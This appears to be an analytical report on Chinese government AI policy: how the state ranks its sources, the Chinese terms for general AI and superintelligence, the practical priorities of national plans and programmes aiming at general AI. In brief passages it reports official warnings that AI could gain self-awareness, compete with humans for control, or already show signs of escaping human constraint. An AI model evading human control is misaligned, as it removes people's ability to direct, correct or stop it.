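# Official Chinese positions on superintelligence, machine consciousness and AI development priorities

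## Who speaks for China on AI, and what the key words mean

China has had a national AI plan since 2017, and most of what its government and ruling Communist Party have published on AI concerns practical use. The plans cover factories, clinics and government offices, and the current national initiative, AI Plus, aims to spread AI through all of them. In April 2025 Xi Jinping, the party's general secretary, chaired a top leadership meeting on AI. The headline of the state news agency's account, Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), included the call to be "strongly oriented toward applications."

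In September 2024, a standards committee under China's internet regulator published a catalogue of AI risks. The catalogue leaves open the possibility that future AI might develop self-awareness and compete with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. In November 2026, the party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, ran an essay that raised a possible threat to human survival from AI. How important these warnings are relative to the use of AI in factories and clinics depends on who wrote and approved each text and what the Chinese words mean.

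### From the Politburo to the laboratory

Speeches by Xi and documents from the Politburo, the party's body of 24 senior officials, outrank everything else. The April 2025 meeting was a "study session", a format described by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. The Politburo listens to a lecture for about two hours, usually from an academic. Party functionaries spend months fitting the lecture to the leader's priorities, with as many as three dress rehearsals. The leader then makes closing remarks, and the public gets only a summary of those remarks, called the "readout". A readout is not law, but officials treat it as guidance and ministries quote it. For example, the industry ministry cited a 2019 study session when it issued guidance on blockchain in 2021. According to ChinaTalk, these sessions mostly consolidate and broadcast opinions the leader already holds. A readout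 is therefore strong evidence that a view is settled, but weaker evidence that policy is changing.

The State Council, China's cabinet, turns such priorities into tasks. In the covering notice to *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), it told every provincial government and ministry to implement the plan. Such an instruction binds the bureaucracy. Companies can legally ignore a plan, though they may miss out on subsidies. Plans are policy in the full sense, but they are long, and a brief mention in one does not make a topic a priority.

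Most AI-specific duties for companies come from regulators, above all the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which oversees the internet, data and AI. Its formal rules are binding, while its guidelines usually carry no penalties of their own but set out what it expects of companies. In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued joint guidelines on AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with tools, and listed "operational loss of control" among the security risks. Binding rules have so far had a different focus, and *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) identifies control of politically sensitive content as their main driver.

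The AI Safety Governance Framework, the catalogue with the self-awareness sentence, ranks below all of these. Now in its third version, it comes from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, working under the CAC's guidance. State-linked technical bodies, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei contributed to version 2.0. The framework is not binding, but standards tend to follow from it. Four months after the first version, TC260 published a draft list of technical standards to implement it, and some of those, on labelling AI-generated content, are now in force. Sheehan and Singer compare the framework to the US standards agency's voluntary risk framework and expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards much faster. If a risk appears in the framework, a broad group of experts has agreed to include it and the regulator has accepted the wording, but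 a rule may or may not follow.

Party newspapers and journals don't make rules. The *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper, reports to the Central Committee's propaganda department, according to a guide to Chinese sources by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The party journal *Qiushi* also belongs to the Central Committee. Their editors tell party members how to think and talk about policy, so a new phrase in either matters even when no ministry acts on it.

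Scientists and company heads come last, and they speak for themselves within limits. According to Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI*, savvy experts do not publicly contradict party guidelines, and a prominent one may sometimes repeat a message on instruction, but they have a good deal of room where the leadership has not made up its mind. Scientists' warnings are evidence of what the state's advisers believe and what the censors tolerate. Company statements are evidence of the company's own ambitions, so when Alibaba publicly embraced both AGI and superintelligence in 2025 (CSET, *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence*, 2025), it committed only itself.

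### Who signs an article

In the party press, the byline matters almost as much as the publication. The plainest case is an essay signed by an official, such as the one on the dangers of AI that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published on 13 September 2026. Thorbecke notes in *AI armageddon looks different from China* that Chen put deepfakes and influence operations first and cyber threats second, and did not mention human extinction. Such an essay carries the authority of the minister's office and is a good guide to what his ministry worries about, but it isn't binding on anyone.

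Other articles appear under the name of a person who does not exist. "Zhong Caiwen", the byline on eight *People's Daily* commentaries on the economy in October 2025, is shared by the propaganda department and the party's financial commission, according to China Media Project's *The Repetition Complex* (2025). The same guide lists "Wang Xingping" as a pen name of the CAC, and The Diplomat's *Pseudonyms With Chinese Characteristics* (2017) lists "Guo Ping" as another. *Secret Codes of Political Propaganda*, a study of the writing teams, explains that party insiders read such names as a code for the unit behind an article.

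Pen names differ in rank because different people approve the articles. According to China Media Project's *Who is Zheng Qingyuan* (2010), the party's Organization Department must clear anything by "Zhong Zuwen", which ranks above "Ren Zhongping", the pen name of the *People's Daily*'s own editorial department. *The Chinese Communist Party's Use of Homophonous Pen Names* concludes that the names represent the views of the organ behind them, but that the newspaper's premium commentaries carry more authority.

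*Qiushi* has a pen name of this kind, "Qiu Shi" ("autumn stone"), which sounds almost like the journal's title. The translator's note to Qiu Shi (2014), *We Must Grasp Ideological Work with a Firm Hand*, treats the name as an obvious sign that the essay gives the editorial board's opinion. The November 2026 essay, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), is instead signed Qing Yuan (2026). That name is not on the China Media Project's list, although it shares two characters with "Zheng Qingyuan", a byline for commentaries on political reform. It looks like a pen name, but it is unclear whose. It is safe to conclude that the editors of the party's leading journal approved the text. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, acknowledges that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a shift in policy.

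An interview commits its publisher least. In January 2026 the *People's Daily* printed *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the world is paying attention to superintelligence"), a conversation between its commentator Peng Fei and Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences (Peng and Zeng, 2026). A month later China Daily ran excerpts in English as *Superintelligence development* (2026), with a note that the views did not necessarily represent those of the newspaper. The opinions are Zeng's, but the editors of the party's main newspaper evidently thought superintelligence was a suitable subject for their readers.

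### The vocabulary

| English | Chinese | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence (ASI) | *chaoji zhineng* 超级智能 | AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field |
| General AI (AGI) | *tongyong rengong zhineng* 通用人工智能 | AI that matches people across most mental tasks; sometimes merely general-purpose AI |
| Singularity | *qidian* 奇点 | A supposed point after which machine progress outruns human understanding and control |
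| Recursive self-improvement | *digui ziwo gaijin* 递归自我改进 | The process by which an AI system helps to build a better successor, which does the same in turn |
| Intelligence explosion | *zhineng baozha* 智能爆炸 or *zhineng baofa* 智能爆发 | A rapid rise in capability that occurs when AI systems improve AI systems |
| Loss of control | *shikong* 失控 | A state in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system |
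| Self-awareness | *ziwo yishi* 自我意识 | A possible future trait of AI in official texts; also "self-consciousness" in English |
| Inherent and derivative risks | *neisheng he yansheng fengxian* 内生和衍生风险 | Dangers that arise in the AI system itself, and dangers that its use causes in society |

Chinese writers do not always use the terms in these senses. In English, superintelligence usually refers only to ability. Zeng's definition also includes consciousness. He describes general AI as an information-processing tool near or at the human level, and superintelligence as a life-like entity that would develop its own consciousness.

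"Consciousness" is a loose word in this literature. Logogram found that a 2021 paper by the computer scientist Huang Tiejun and six co-authors uses it in at least two senses. In one place it apparently means the mental machinery that lets people learn from few examples, and elsewhere it means a quality that leads a machine to evade human control. A Chinese warning about self-aware AI may therefore have nothing to do with whether machines feel anything.

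"Intelligence explosion" has two Chinese translations. In a column on the Sina Finance website, *人类生存风险与前沿人工智能研究* ("Human existential risk and frontier AI research"), Yu (2026) uses *zhineng baozha* (literally "intelligence explosion") for a phase in which automated researchers make ten years of progress in one year. Qing Yuan uses *zhineng baofa*, which some Chinese readers take as a milder "burst", according to jacquesthibs.

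"Singularity" is mostly a popular term. In *用善治引领“智能向善”* ("Guiding AI toward good through good governance") (Li and Zhu, 2026), commentators from the *People's Daily* and Shanghai's *Liberation Daily* discuss AI policy, and Zhu urges people to guard against risks before the "singularity" arrives. Both "singularity" and the "awakening" of AI appear in quotation marks there.

### One phrase, two policies

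"General AI" causes the most trouble because the Chinese phrase, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, covers both a machine with human-level intelligence and a model that serves many purposes, such as a chatbot. The standard example is a sentence the Politburo issued after its meeting on 28 April 2023, which told officials to take the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng* seriously, build an environment for innovation and guard against risks. Jiang and Feng, in *China's leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks*, reported this in English as a statement about AGI. On their reading, China's leaders had endorsed the pursuit of human-level AI five months after the release of ChatGPT. If the phrase is translated as "general-purpose AI", the Politburo was making the much more ordinary request that China not miss out on large language models.

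The setting favours the ordinary reading. The Politburo had met to discuss the economy, and the technology passage in ChinaTalk's *Xi Talks AGI + The UK's S&T Policy Renaissance* is about modern industry and new energy vehicles. In *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, Heide cites the state-run *Economic Daily*, which quoted the sentence and defined the term as AI with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability", without including human-level performance. Within weeks, Beijing's city government issued measures on computing power, training data and large models, though it also promised research on reasoning and on alternative routes to general systems.

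William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, who study Chinese technology at Georgetown University, reject the distinction. They told Kuo, in *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence*, that their team had gone through thousands of Chinese AI documents and found the two terms interchangeable, often with "AGI" in parentheses after the Chinese. They also note that the researcher Pei Wang proposed the phrase for the same concept that his colleague Ben Goertzel popularized as AGI. This is good evidence of how Chinese AI specialists write, but weaker evidence of what a committee of politicians meant in a sentence about the economy.

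The choice of translation can change what a text appears to say about China's goals. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* treats the goal as AGI and concludes that its pursuit is a top priority of the party's technology planners. People argued about the translation again in 2026 over half a sentence on general AI in the new five-year plan, as the discussion under *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* shows. No single translation fits every text. An "AGI" in parentheses or a comparison with human ability can show which meaning applies, but without such a sign the phrase is ambiguous.

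### Development and security

Nearly every official text on AI contains some version of the formula *tongchou fazhan he anquan*, "to coordinate development and security". *Anquan* covers both "safety" and "security", so English versions vary. Rediff's *Why China Is Pushing For International AI Governance* (2026) reports that Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said in September 2026 that Beijing puts equal emphasis on the two. Li, the *People's Daily* commentator, wanted AI to be a fine horse that runs both fast and steadily. The Politburo's 2023 sentence follows the same pattern, with development first and risk prevention at the end.

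The formula gives no rule for choosing between the two aims when they conflict. Officials can cite it both to subsidize a new model and to delay it for testing. Arcesati and Creemers introduce a set of translated policy texts in *Chinese Assessments of AI*, and Arcesati finds that security and development both reinforce and compete with each other in these texts. Sheehan and Singer judged in October 2025 that China gave development more weight than risk in both rhetoric and action. A warning in a Chinese document therefore doesn't by itself show that the authorities intend to slow development. Qing Yuan, for example, warns of a threat to human survival but also calls for leaving industry room to experiment.

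### What a published text leaves out

Censorship shapes all of this material, often before a censor sees it, because authors guess at limits that are real but unclear. In September 2026 Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the AI company DeepSeek, speculated in a blog post that AI might lead to communism, then broke off, saying the rest might not get past the censors. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* found the post still online days later, with sympathetic coverage in a state-owned outlet.

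Chinese statements on AI also vary with their audience. *China-US collaboration in AI not an option but an imperative*, a September 2026 editorial for foreign readers in the state newspaper *Global Times*, accepted that AI risks are real but accused leading American companies of using them to keep competitors out. Two months later Qing Yuan told party readers in Chinese that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraint. Timing may explain some of the difference, but some surely comes from the readership. Official translations can also change the meaning. In April 2025 Xi called AI a potential "international" public good, but Xinhua's English report said "global", which ChinaTalk considers a mistranslation. Still, Chinese safety talk is more than a show for foreigners. Sheehan and Singer conclude that the Safety Governance Framework mainly addresses Chinese ministries,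 standards bodies and developers, and many of the scientists' warnings that Logogram collected come from speeches in Chinese to Chinese audiences.

Omissions from official texts are especially hard to interpret. Helen Toner, an analyst at Georgetown, observed in DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI* that the April 2025 readout mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. But it also omits generative AI, large language models and agents, and nobody thinks the Chinese state was indifferent to those. Nor is an omission evidence of a secret programme, since a government could publish the same readout whether or not it had one. ChinaTalk found the readout ambiguous about AGI because Xi put no particular emphasis on it, yet his plans to coordinate computing power and share data are the kind of mobilization that a push for it would probably require.

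## National plans and the priority given to practical use

China's AI plans are long and full of dates, so they show priorities better than the summary of a single Politburo meeting. The most important are the 2017 development plan, the August 2025 AI Plus opinions and the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030). Their headline AI targets concern the size of the industry and how widely people and firms use its products. No target concerns superintelligence, the singularity or machine consciousness. The Five-Year Plan mentions general AI in half a sentence, without a date or a number.

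### The 2017 plan

The State Council released the New Generation AI Development Plan on 20 July 2017. The English text, DigiChina's *China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan'* (2017), lists goals for three dates. China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some technologies and applications by 2025, and be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan also set minimum sizes for the industry at each date.

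| Year | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 150 billion yuan | 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | 400 billion yuan | 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) | 10 trillion yuan |

The plan's research agenda was more ambitious than these figures suggest. The plan aimed for China to occupy the "commanding heights of AI technology" by 2030, and it ordered work on brain-inspired computing, quantum AI and machines that learn on their own. It also called for systems whose learning and reflection "approach or exceed human intelligence levels". That passage is about "hybrid" intelligence, in which a person stays in the loop and works with the machine, although out of context it looks like a bid for superintelligence. The phrase "super intelligent computing", which also appears in the English text, refers to very large computers.

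None of the 2017 plan's goals for 2020, 2025 or 2030 mentions general AI. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026), a note from a policy research firm, describes the 2026 Five-Year Plan as the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. The dangers listed in the 2017 plan are lost jobs, strains on the law, invasions of privacy and friction between countries. The plan's aim was to keep AI "safe, reliable, and controllable", a phrase that has recurred in Chinese documents since.

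The 2017 New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan already included practical use as a principle. Under the plan, officials were to follow the market and "remain oriented toward application", and Xi repeated this instruction nearly eight years later, in 2025. Intended uses included factories, hospitals, farms and cities, as well as national defence.

### The study session of April 2025

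The readout of Xi's study session on 25 April 2025 has no dates or numbers and, as Toner observed, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Besides calling for applications, Xi told officials to concentrate on high-end chips and basic software, and to set up systems for monitoring the technology, warning of risks and responding to emergencies. Four months later the State Council included the same three systems in its AI Plus opinions. The Five-Year Plan took up his point about hardware and software, promising a home-grown "ecosystem" of both that China controls.

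### AI Plus

The government first announced AI Plus in 2024. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, dated 21 August 2025, gives every province and ministry detailed instructions in six areas. Documents of this kind are officially called "opinions", but they are orders to the bureaucracy.

| Area | Examples of what the State Council asked for |
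|---|---|
| Science and technology | AI models for research, shared scientific datasets, faster product development |
| Industry | AI in design, trial production and operations; farm robots and drones; AI agents in finance, law and logistics |
| Consumption | AI phones and computers, connected cars, home robots, companion apps |
| Livelihoods | AI in work, schools, health care, elder care and culture |
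| Governance | AI in government offices, city management, policing, disaster relief and environmental monitoring |
| Global cooperation | Open-source technology, help for developing countries, a leading role for the United Nations |

Eight supporting tasks follow, on models, data, computing power, testing sites, open-source software, talent, regulation and security.

The Chinese text of the opinions calls for the penetration rate of "new-generation smart terminals, AI agents and other applications" to pass 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. The Star's *China's five-year plan emphasises 'orderly' AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026) describes the 2030 target more broadly, as integrating AI into 90 per cent of China's economy. The opinions list connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots, smart-home devices and wearables as smart terminals. Much of the target could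 be met as people replace their old phones, even if few factories changed how they worked.

The opinions also do not specify what the 90 per cent measures, which could be people, households, firms or devices sold. The choice would greatly affect how hard the target is to meet. For 2035 they give no figure, only the aim that China will have fully entered the stage of an "intelligent economy" and "intelligent society".

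In health care, the State Council asked officials to explore providing everyone with a high-quality AI health assistant, and to use AI in diagnosis, health management and medical insurance. This was meant to raise the capacity of *jiceng* care, the lowest tier of the health system, where patients see village and township doctors. In education, it wanted AI used in every part of teaching, including as study companions and virtual teachers. It also wanted schools to shift from passing on knowledge to building ability, and to tailor teaching to individual aptitudes on a large scale.

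The State Council's programme lists elder care under consumption, as a service that AI should improve, along with housekeeping and travel. Under livelihoods, it calls for AI to provide emotional comfort and companionship and to help care for old people, small children and the disabled. For government offices, it describes systems that identify what people need, plan services in advance and handle the paperwork from start to finish. The same chapter calls for more AI in policing and in identifying information online, so the programme's "public services" include surveillance and censorship.

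None of these services has a numerical target of its own, and the wording is more cautious than for industry. Officials should "vigorously develop" smart manufacturing equipment, but bring AI into diagnosis "in an orderly fashion" and into government work in a "safe, steady, and orderly fashion". The State Council apparently considered a bad diagnosis or a wrongly refused benefit more harmful than a faulty production line.

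The Chinese text does not mention general AI, superintelligence, the singularity or machine consciousness. The model risks it lists are opaque decisions, hallucinations (confident false answers) and algorithmic bias. The omission of superintelligence is good evidence that the State Council was not assigning work on it in August 2025. Some in the state may still have been pursuing general AI, since the opinions also support new model architectures, several competing technical approaches and very large computing clusters, all of which would help a laboratory trying to build it.

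### The 15th Five-Year Plan

The national legislature approved the 15th Five-Year Plan on 12 March 2026, and the government published it the next day. Many of its 62 chapters mention AI, and the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *15th Five Year Plan (2026-2030) mentions artificial intelligence* counted more than 50 mentions in the draft. Most of the substance on AI is in three chapters, which cover computing power, the use of AI and its regulation.

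The first of these contains the half-sentence on general AI. The drafters encouraged innovation in multimodal AI (which handles images and sound as well as text), agents, robots and swarms of cooperating machines, then said China should explore paths to *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026) translated this as "artificial general intelligence", and state news editors presumably knew how foreigners would read it. But in the next sentence of the Chinese text, the drafters used *tongyong* to describe general-purpose large models, as opposed to models for a single industry. Whichever meaning they intended, they chose about the weakest verb they could, "explore", and attached no deadline, budget or responsible ministry to the phrase.

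The 2026 plan was firmer about practical use. In 2017 the aim had been to hold the commanding heights of AI technology, whereas in 2026 it was to seize the commanding heights of AI's application in industry. This change should not be overstated, because the plan also calls for China to take the lead in science and technology generally. But for AI in particular, it now defined leadership by use. *China's Next Technology Push*, an analysis from the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, similarly concludes that Beijing is prioritizing broad deployment over an exclusive focus on the frontier.

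The plan is slightly more cautious about computing power than AI Plus. In August 2025 the State Council wanted faster progress on very large AI computing clusters. Seven months later the planners promised to assess the case for building them. They also set a general rule that infrastructure should be built only moderately ahead of demand. A government that expected the largest cluster to decide a race to superintelligence would probably have committed more firmly to building such clusters, although it could also have kept such a project out of a public plan.

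The sentence in the Chinese plan that pledges "extraordinary measures" covers computer chips, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing, but not AI. Press reports made the plan sound more like a crash programme for AI than it was. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026), for example, says China pledged such measures to become a leader in AI, quantum technology and other fields. The plan uses similar language about AI in one other place, where it calls for an exceptional expansion of university courses in AI and chips.

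The plan has no passage on superintelligence, the singularity or conscious machines. It uses the Chinese word for consciousness, *yishi*, only for people, as in the "Four Consciousnesses", a slogan about the political loyalty expected of party members. In its chapter on regulation, the plan promises a system to manage risk over the whole life of an AI system, with monitoring, warnings and emergency response. It names misuse of data, deepfakes and leaks of private information as abuses. It does not mention loss of control there, although TC260 had listed it among the risks of AI well before.

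### Why officials put use first

Officials most often cite economic growth as the reason for putting AI to practical use. In 2017 the State Council described AI as a new engine for a slowing economy. The opening chapter of the 2026 *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, in EUCLERA's English version, is more specific about the economic problems. It describes sluggish demand, strong supply, pressure on jobs and incomes, and a "formidable" task of finding new sources of growth. AI Plus is meant to address both supply and demand by making factories more productive and giving households new things to buy.

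An ageing population is another reason for the priority given to practical use. In 2017 the State Council named it as a challenge that AI in medicine, pensions and other services could ease. In 2025 it proposed using AI for jobs where workers are scarce or conditions are dangerous. But China also has too few good jobs for its workers. The State Council wanted the risks to employment assessed and innovation steered towards fields that create jobs, and the Five-Year Plan has a similar line on AI and employment.

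Officials also argue that China should compete where it is strong. The AI Plus opinions begin by listing China's advantages, which are abundant data, a complete industrial system and many settings in which to use AI. The list does not include advanced chips, which the State Council had already named in 2017 as one of the areas where China lagged behind developed countries. Since then the United States and its partners have restricted exports of advanced semiconductors to China, and DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) notes that this is the first five-year plan written under those controls.

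Officials present the shortage of chips as a weakness to repair, and none of these plans gives it as the reason for putting applications first. It is still reasonable to infer a connection, because training the largest models takes huge numbers of advanced chips, and a country short of them has good reason to compete on how well it uses the models it has.

Chinese planners expect practical use to advance research. In the AI Plus opinions, demand for new applications is meant to prompt scientific breakthroughs, and in the Five-Year Plan, work on high-value uses is meant to improve the models themselves. On this view, hospitals and factories that use AI also provide its developers with data, revenue and technical problems to solve. Putting applications first could therefore speed up the development of more general systems, even if nobody had set them as the goal.

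### From a national plan to a local quota

State Council plans rarely specify who must do what by when, so ministries write narrower ones. Five months after the 2017 plan, the industry ministry issued a three-year programme with measurable goals, translated in DigiChina's *Chinese Government Outlines AI Ambitions Through 2020*. The AI Plus opinions put the National Development and Reform Commission, the central planning agency, in charge of coordination, and other bodies again wrote plans for their own fields. In December 2025 eight central bodies issued a plan for manufacturing. It includes selecting 1,000 benchmark enterprises, according to CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*. Similar documents cover energy and schools, and CSET has translated the one for schools as *"AI + Education" Action Plan*.

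Provinces and large cities then set their own targets, which tend to be ambitious. For example, the government of Chongqing, a southwestern municipality that ranks as a province, sent its own AI Plus plan to every district and department on 13 December 2025, less than four months after the State Council's opinions. In July 2026 it added a plan for the rest of the decade, *重庆市"十五五"人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026) ("AI development plan for the 15th Five-Year Plan period").

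| Penetration of smart terminals, agents and similar applications | National target | Chongqing's target |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | None | Over 70% |
| 2027 | Over 70% | Over 80% |
| 2030 | Over 90% | Over 90% |

Chongqing promised to reach the national target for 2027 a year early. It also wants the core industries of its intelligent economy to exceed 250 billion yuan by 2030, about a quarter of the figure that state media give for the whole country in 2025. Local leaders have reason to promise more than they were asked for, because Beijing sees their targets long before it sees the results. The Five-Year Plan seems to address this habit when it tells officials to hold a "correct view of political achievement" and to start from actual conditions.

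In the AI Plus opinions, the State Council promised more public funding, government purchases of AI products, long-term investment capital and arrangements to share the losses when projects fail. The Five-Year Plan adds support for government purchases of computing services and for the leasing of computing power, and promises to lower costs for small firms. Central funds should go first to the strategic tasks and major projects named in the plan. Neither document gives a figure for AI spending. The Five-Year Plan calls for research spending to grow by at least 7 per cent a year, but that target covers public and private money across every field of science. Targets for AI adoption therefore don't show how much the state will spend on it, or how that compares with its spending on frontier research.

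Pilot schemes let officials test a use of AI before they spread it. AI Plus provides for national "pilot bases", where companies try out applications before full-scale production. It also provides for rules that tolerate some failed experiments. Ministries and provinces are then supposed to copy what works.

Under the Five-Year Plan, every region and department has to report its progress to the party leadership, and the government evaluates the whole plan at the midpoint and at the end. Party discipline inspectors and auditors also help supervise it. The planners want particular bodies to be responsible for binding indicators and for tasks such as public services and security, but for industrial development they want officials to create favourable conditions and leave more to the market. Most of AI Plus falls under industrial development, so a city that misses its AI target probably faces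 milder consequences than one that misses its pollution target.

*China's AI Ambitions*, from the European Chamber, the lobby for European companies in China, observes that State Council papers tend to mobilize local governments and private firms quickly, but that a top-level plan does not guarantee success.

### From the plan to the clinic

Health care shows how much detail national instructions lose at the local level. In August 2025 the State Council asked for AI that would raise the capacity of local clinics. The Five-Year Plan repeated the request in March 2026 and linked it to equal access to basic services. Chongqing's order lists livelihoods, the heading that covers health care in the national document, as one of six fields in which the city wants AI deeply integrated by 2027. The 80 per cent target for that year covers smart devices and agents in general, so a clinic's diagnostic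 software and a new phone could both count towards it.

State media describe systems like those the plans call for in use elsewhere in the country. In *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*, a *Global Times* article, Chen and Gu (2026) report on an "AI Medical Assistant" made by iFLYTEK and used in Nanchong, Sichuan, and Bozhou, Anhui. It guides doctors through a structured consultation, offers prompts and helps write the medical record. They write that it has "significantly improved" the speed and consistency of record-keeping. *A vision for AI development* (2026), an article in the state magazine *Beijing Review*, reports that AI devices at the People's Hospital of Juxian County in Shandong reduce the number of lung nodules that doctors miss.

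Neither article gives figures for how many doctors use the system, how many patients they have seen with it, or error rates before and after. The reports are fair evidence that the tools exist outside the richest cities and that editors consider them success stories, but they do not establish that patients are better off. The same applies to the magazine's examples from other services, such as Shanghai's humanoid traffic robots and the iFLYTEK software that reviews documents for lawyers and judges. The magazine adds that the legal tools do not replace human judgment.

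### Adoption by 2026

In August 2026 Chen and Gu reported that more than 30 per cent of China's larger manufacturers had adopted AI. These are firms officially classed as "above designated size", which for industry means annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan, or a little under $3 million. Chen and Gu also put the number of people who use generative AI at over 600 million, more than two-fifths of the population, and the core industries of the intelligent economy at over 1 trillion yuan. *Beijing Review* gives the same figure for the core AI industry in 2025.

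Chen and Gu introduce their figures with "data show" without naming an agency, and the *Beijing Review* article gives no source either. Neither explains what a factory must do to count as an adopter, so one that uses a camera system to spot scratched parts might count the same as one that has rebuilt its whole production line around AI.

At face value, the industry reached the 2017 plan's 2030 target five years early, and was at least two and a half times the plan's target for 2025. Part of the gap may come from a change in definition, because "core industries of the intelligent economy" could cover more businesses than the 2017 plan's "core AI industry". But the gap is large, and the plan did not account for chatbots with hundreds of millions of users.

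The figure for manufacturers is the least favourable of the three and probably the most informative about AI Plus. Fewer than a third of larger factories use AI, and that share would have to more than double within about a year if the 70 per cent target for 2027 applied to them. But the State Council set the target for devices, agents and similar applications, so China could meet it even if most of its factories had not yet adopted AI.

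## Research programmes and companies that aim at general AI

China's national plans favour practical uses of AI, but Beijing's city government has backed an institute for general AI since 2020, and the heads of several leading companies say openly that they want to build general AI. Analysts disagree about whether these efforts amount to a goal of the state. Some observers conclude from the national plans that China is not trying to build general AI. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* cites Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Selina Xu, who argue that general AI distracts American firms while China concentrates on near-term applications. Their argument fairly describes the central plans, but not all Chinese AI.

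### The two-track argument

Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation argued in October 2025 that China's leaders pursue frontier research and wide deployment as two tracks of one strategy. In his account, deployment brings commercial returns and political legitimacy, and research breakthroughs give China general models under its own control.

Johnson worked from policy texts, readouts of official meetings and company statements, arranged by date. The earliest is the 2017 plan, whose research agenda includes "data-driven" models and theories of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. In 2018 Xi urged scientists to venture into AI's "uncharted zones", and from 2020 cities and provinces set up schemes for general AI. The latest sources are the ministry meetings and AI Plus opinions of 2025. Johnson did not count documents, money or staff, so the analysis can show that several levels of government aim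 for general AI, but not how large that ambition is relative to the state's other goals for AI.

The argument is weakest for the central government. Chan (2026) points out in *Does China care about AGI?* that the phrase occurs only once in the 2017 plan, in passing. Xi did not use it in 2018, as Johnson acknowledges. In June 2025 the industry ministry asked for "general large models" alongside models for particular industries, which is the ordinary distinction between general-purpose and specialized products. The AI Plus opinions never mention general AI, but Johnson sees "applied AGI" in them because they promote agents and large models. By that standard, almost any government that supports modern AI is pursuing general AI.

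### The Georgetown study

The evidence from laboratories is stronger, and the Georgetown team had already examined it more systematically. For *China's Advanced AI Research*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022) searched Chinese-language websites, academic journals and lists of conference speakers for evidence of who in China was taking steps towards general AI. They profiled ten organizations on each of three research paths, although one, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, appears twice.

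Companies such as Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei dominate the path based on computation, in which developers train large models on large amounts of data. Researchers on the brain-inspired path try to copy how biological brains work. Those at an institute in Suzhou, for example, image mammalian brains at high resolution and hope to use the patterns of connection to improve AI. The third path links people to machines through brain-computer interfaces, or uses chips that behave like neurons. In 2020 Zhejiang Lab and Zhejiang University built a computer from 792 such chips. It can emulate about 120 million neurons, roughly as many as a mouse has.

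Hannas and colleagues also counted research grants for brain-related AI from China's main science foundation. Their incomplete data for 2018 and 2019 contained 118 grants worth $13.7 million in total, an average of about $116,000 each. Their count excludes two unusually large awards for brain mapping and imaging, worth another $13 million together. Local governments often add to such grants, and some spend far more. In 2018 a brain-science centre of the Chinese Academy of Sciences set up a research park with Shanghai's backing and a budget of $1.5 billion.

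The study shows that Chinese research on general AI is broad and that the state pays for much of it. But the team defined general AI as software that works autonomously in new situations, whether or not it reaches human level, and used the term as a synonym for "advanced AI". Their list therefore includes a Shanghai hospital centre that uses brain implants to treat depression. The study predates ChatGPT and does not list DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax, three of the companies that now talk most about general AI.

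### Institutes and city policies

The clearest case of state support is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI). The Beijing city government and the science and education ministries backed its creation in 2020, and Peking and Tsinghua universities are partners. Its director, Zhu Songchun, returned from the University of California, Los Angeles, to lead it. The institute aims to build a "general intelligent agent" with the core mental abilities of a person and planned to employ 1,000 researchers. According to Hannas and colleagues, it was the first state AI facility with general AI in its name.

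They predicted that Shanghai and then the provinces would copy it. By February 2026, Chan had listed a general AI institute in Chongqing and a new research centre at the University of Science and Technology of China in Hefei. Local governments have also used competitions, subsidies and ordinary laboratories.

| Date | Place | Institution or policy | Link to general AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Shenzhen | Pengcheng Lab, founded by the city and Guangdong province | Large models; its director expects narrow AI to develop into general AI |
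| 2020 | Beijing | BIGAI | Human-like "general intelligent agents" |
| May 2023 | Beijing | Measures to promote innovation in general AI | Shared computing power, open datasets, tests for general AI and "new paths" towards it |
| 2023–2025 | Anhui | Three-year action plan for general AI | A national contest with over 300 teams; multimillion-dollar subsidies for some winning projects |
| April 2025 | Shanghai | Notice on new-generation general AI | Research on robots, science, spatial reasoning, groups of machines and brain-inspired systems |

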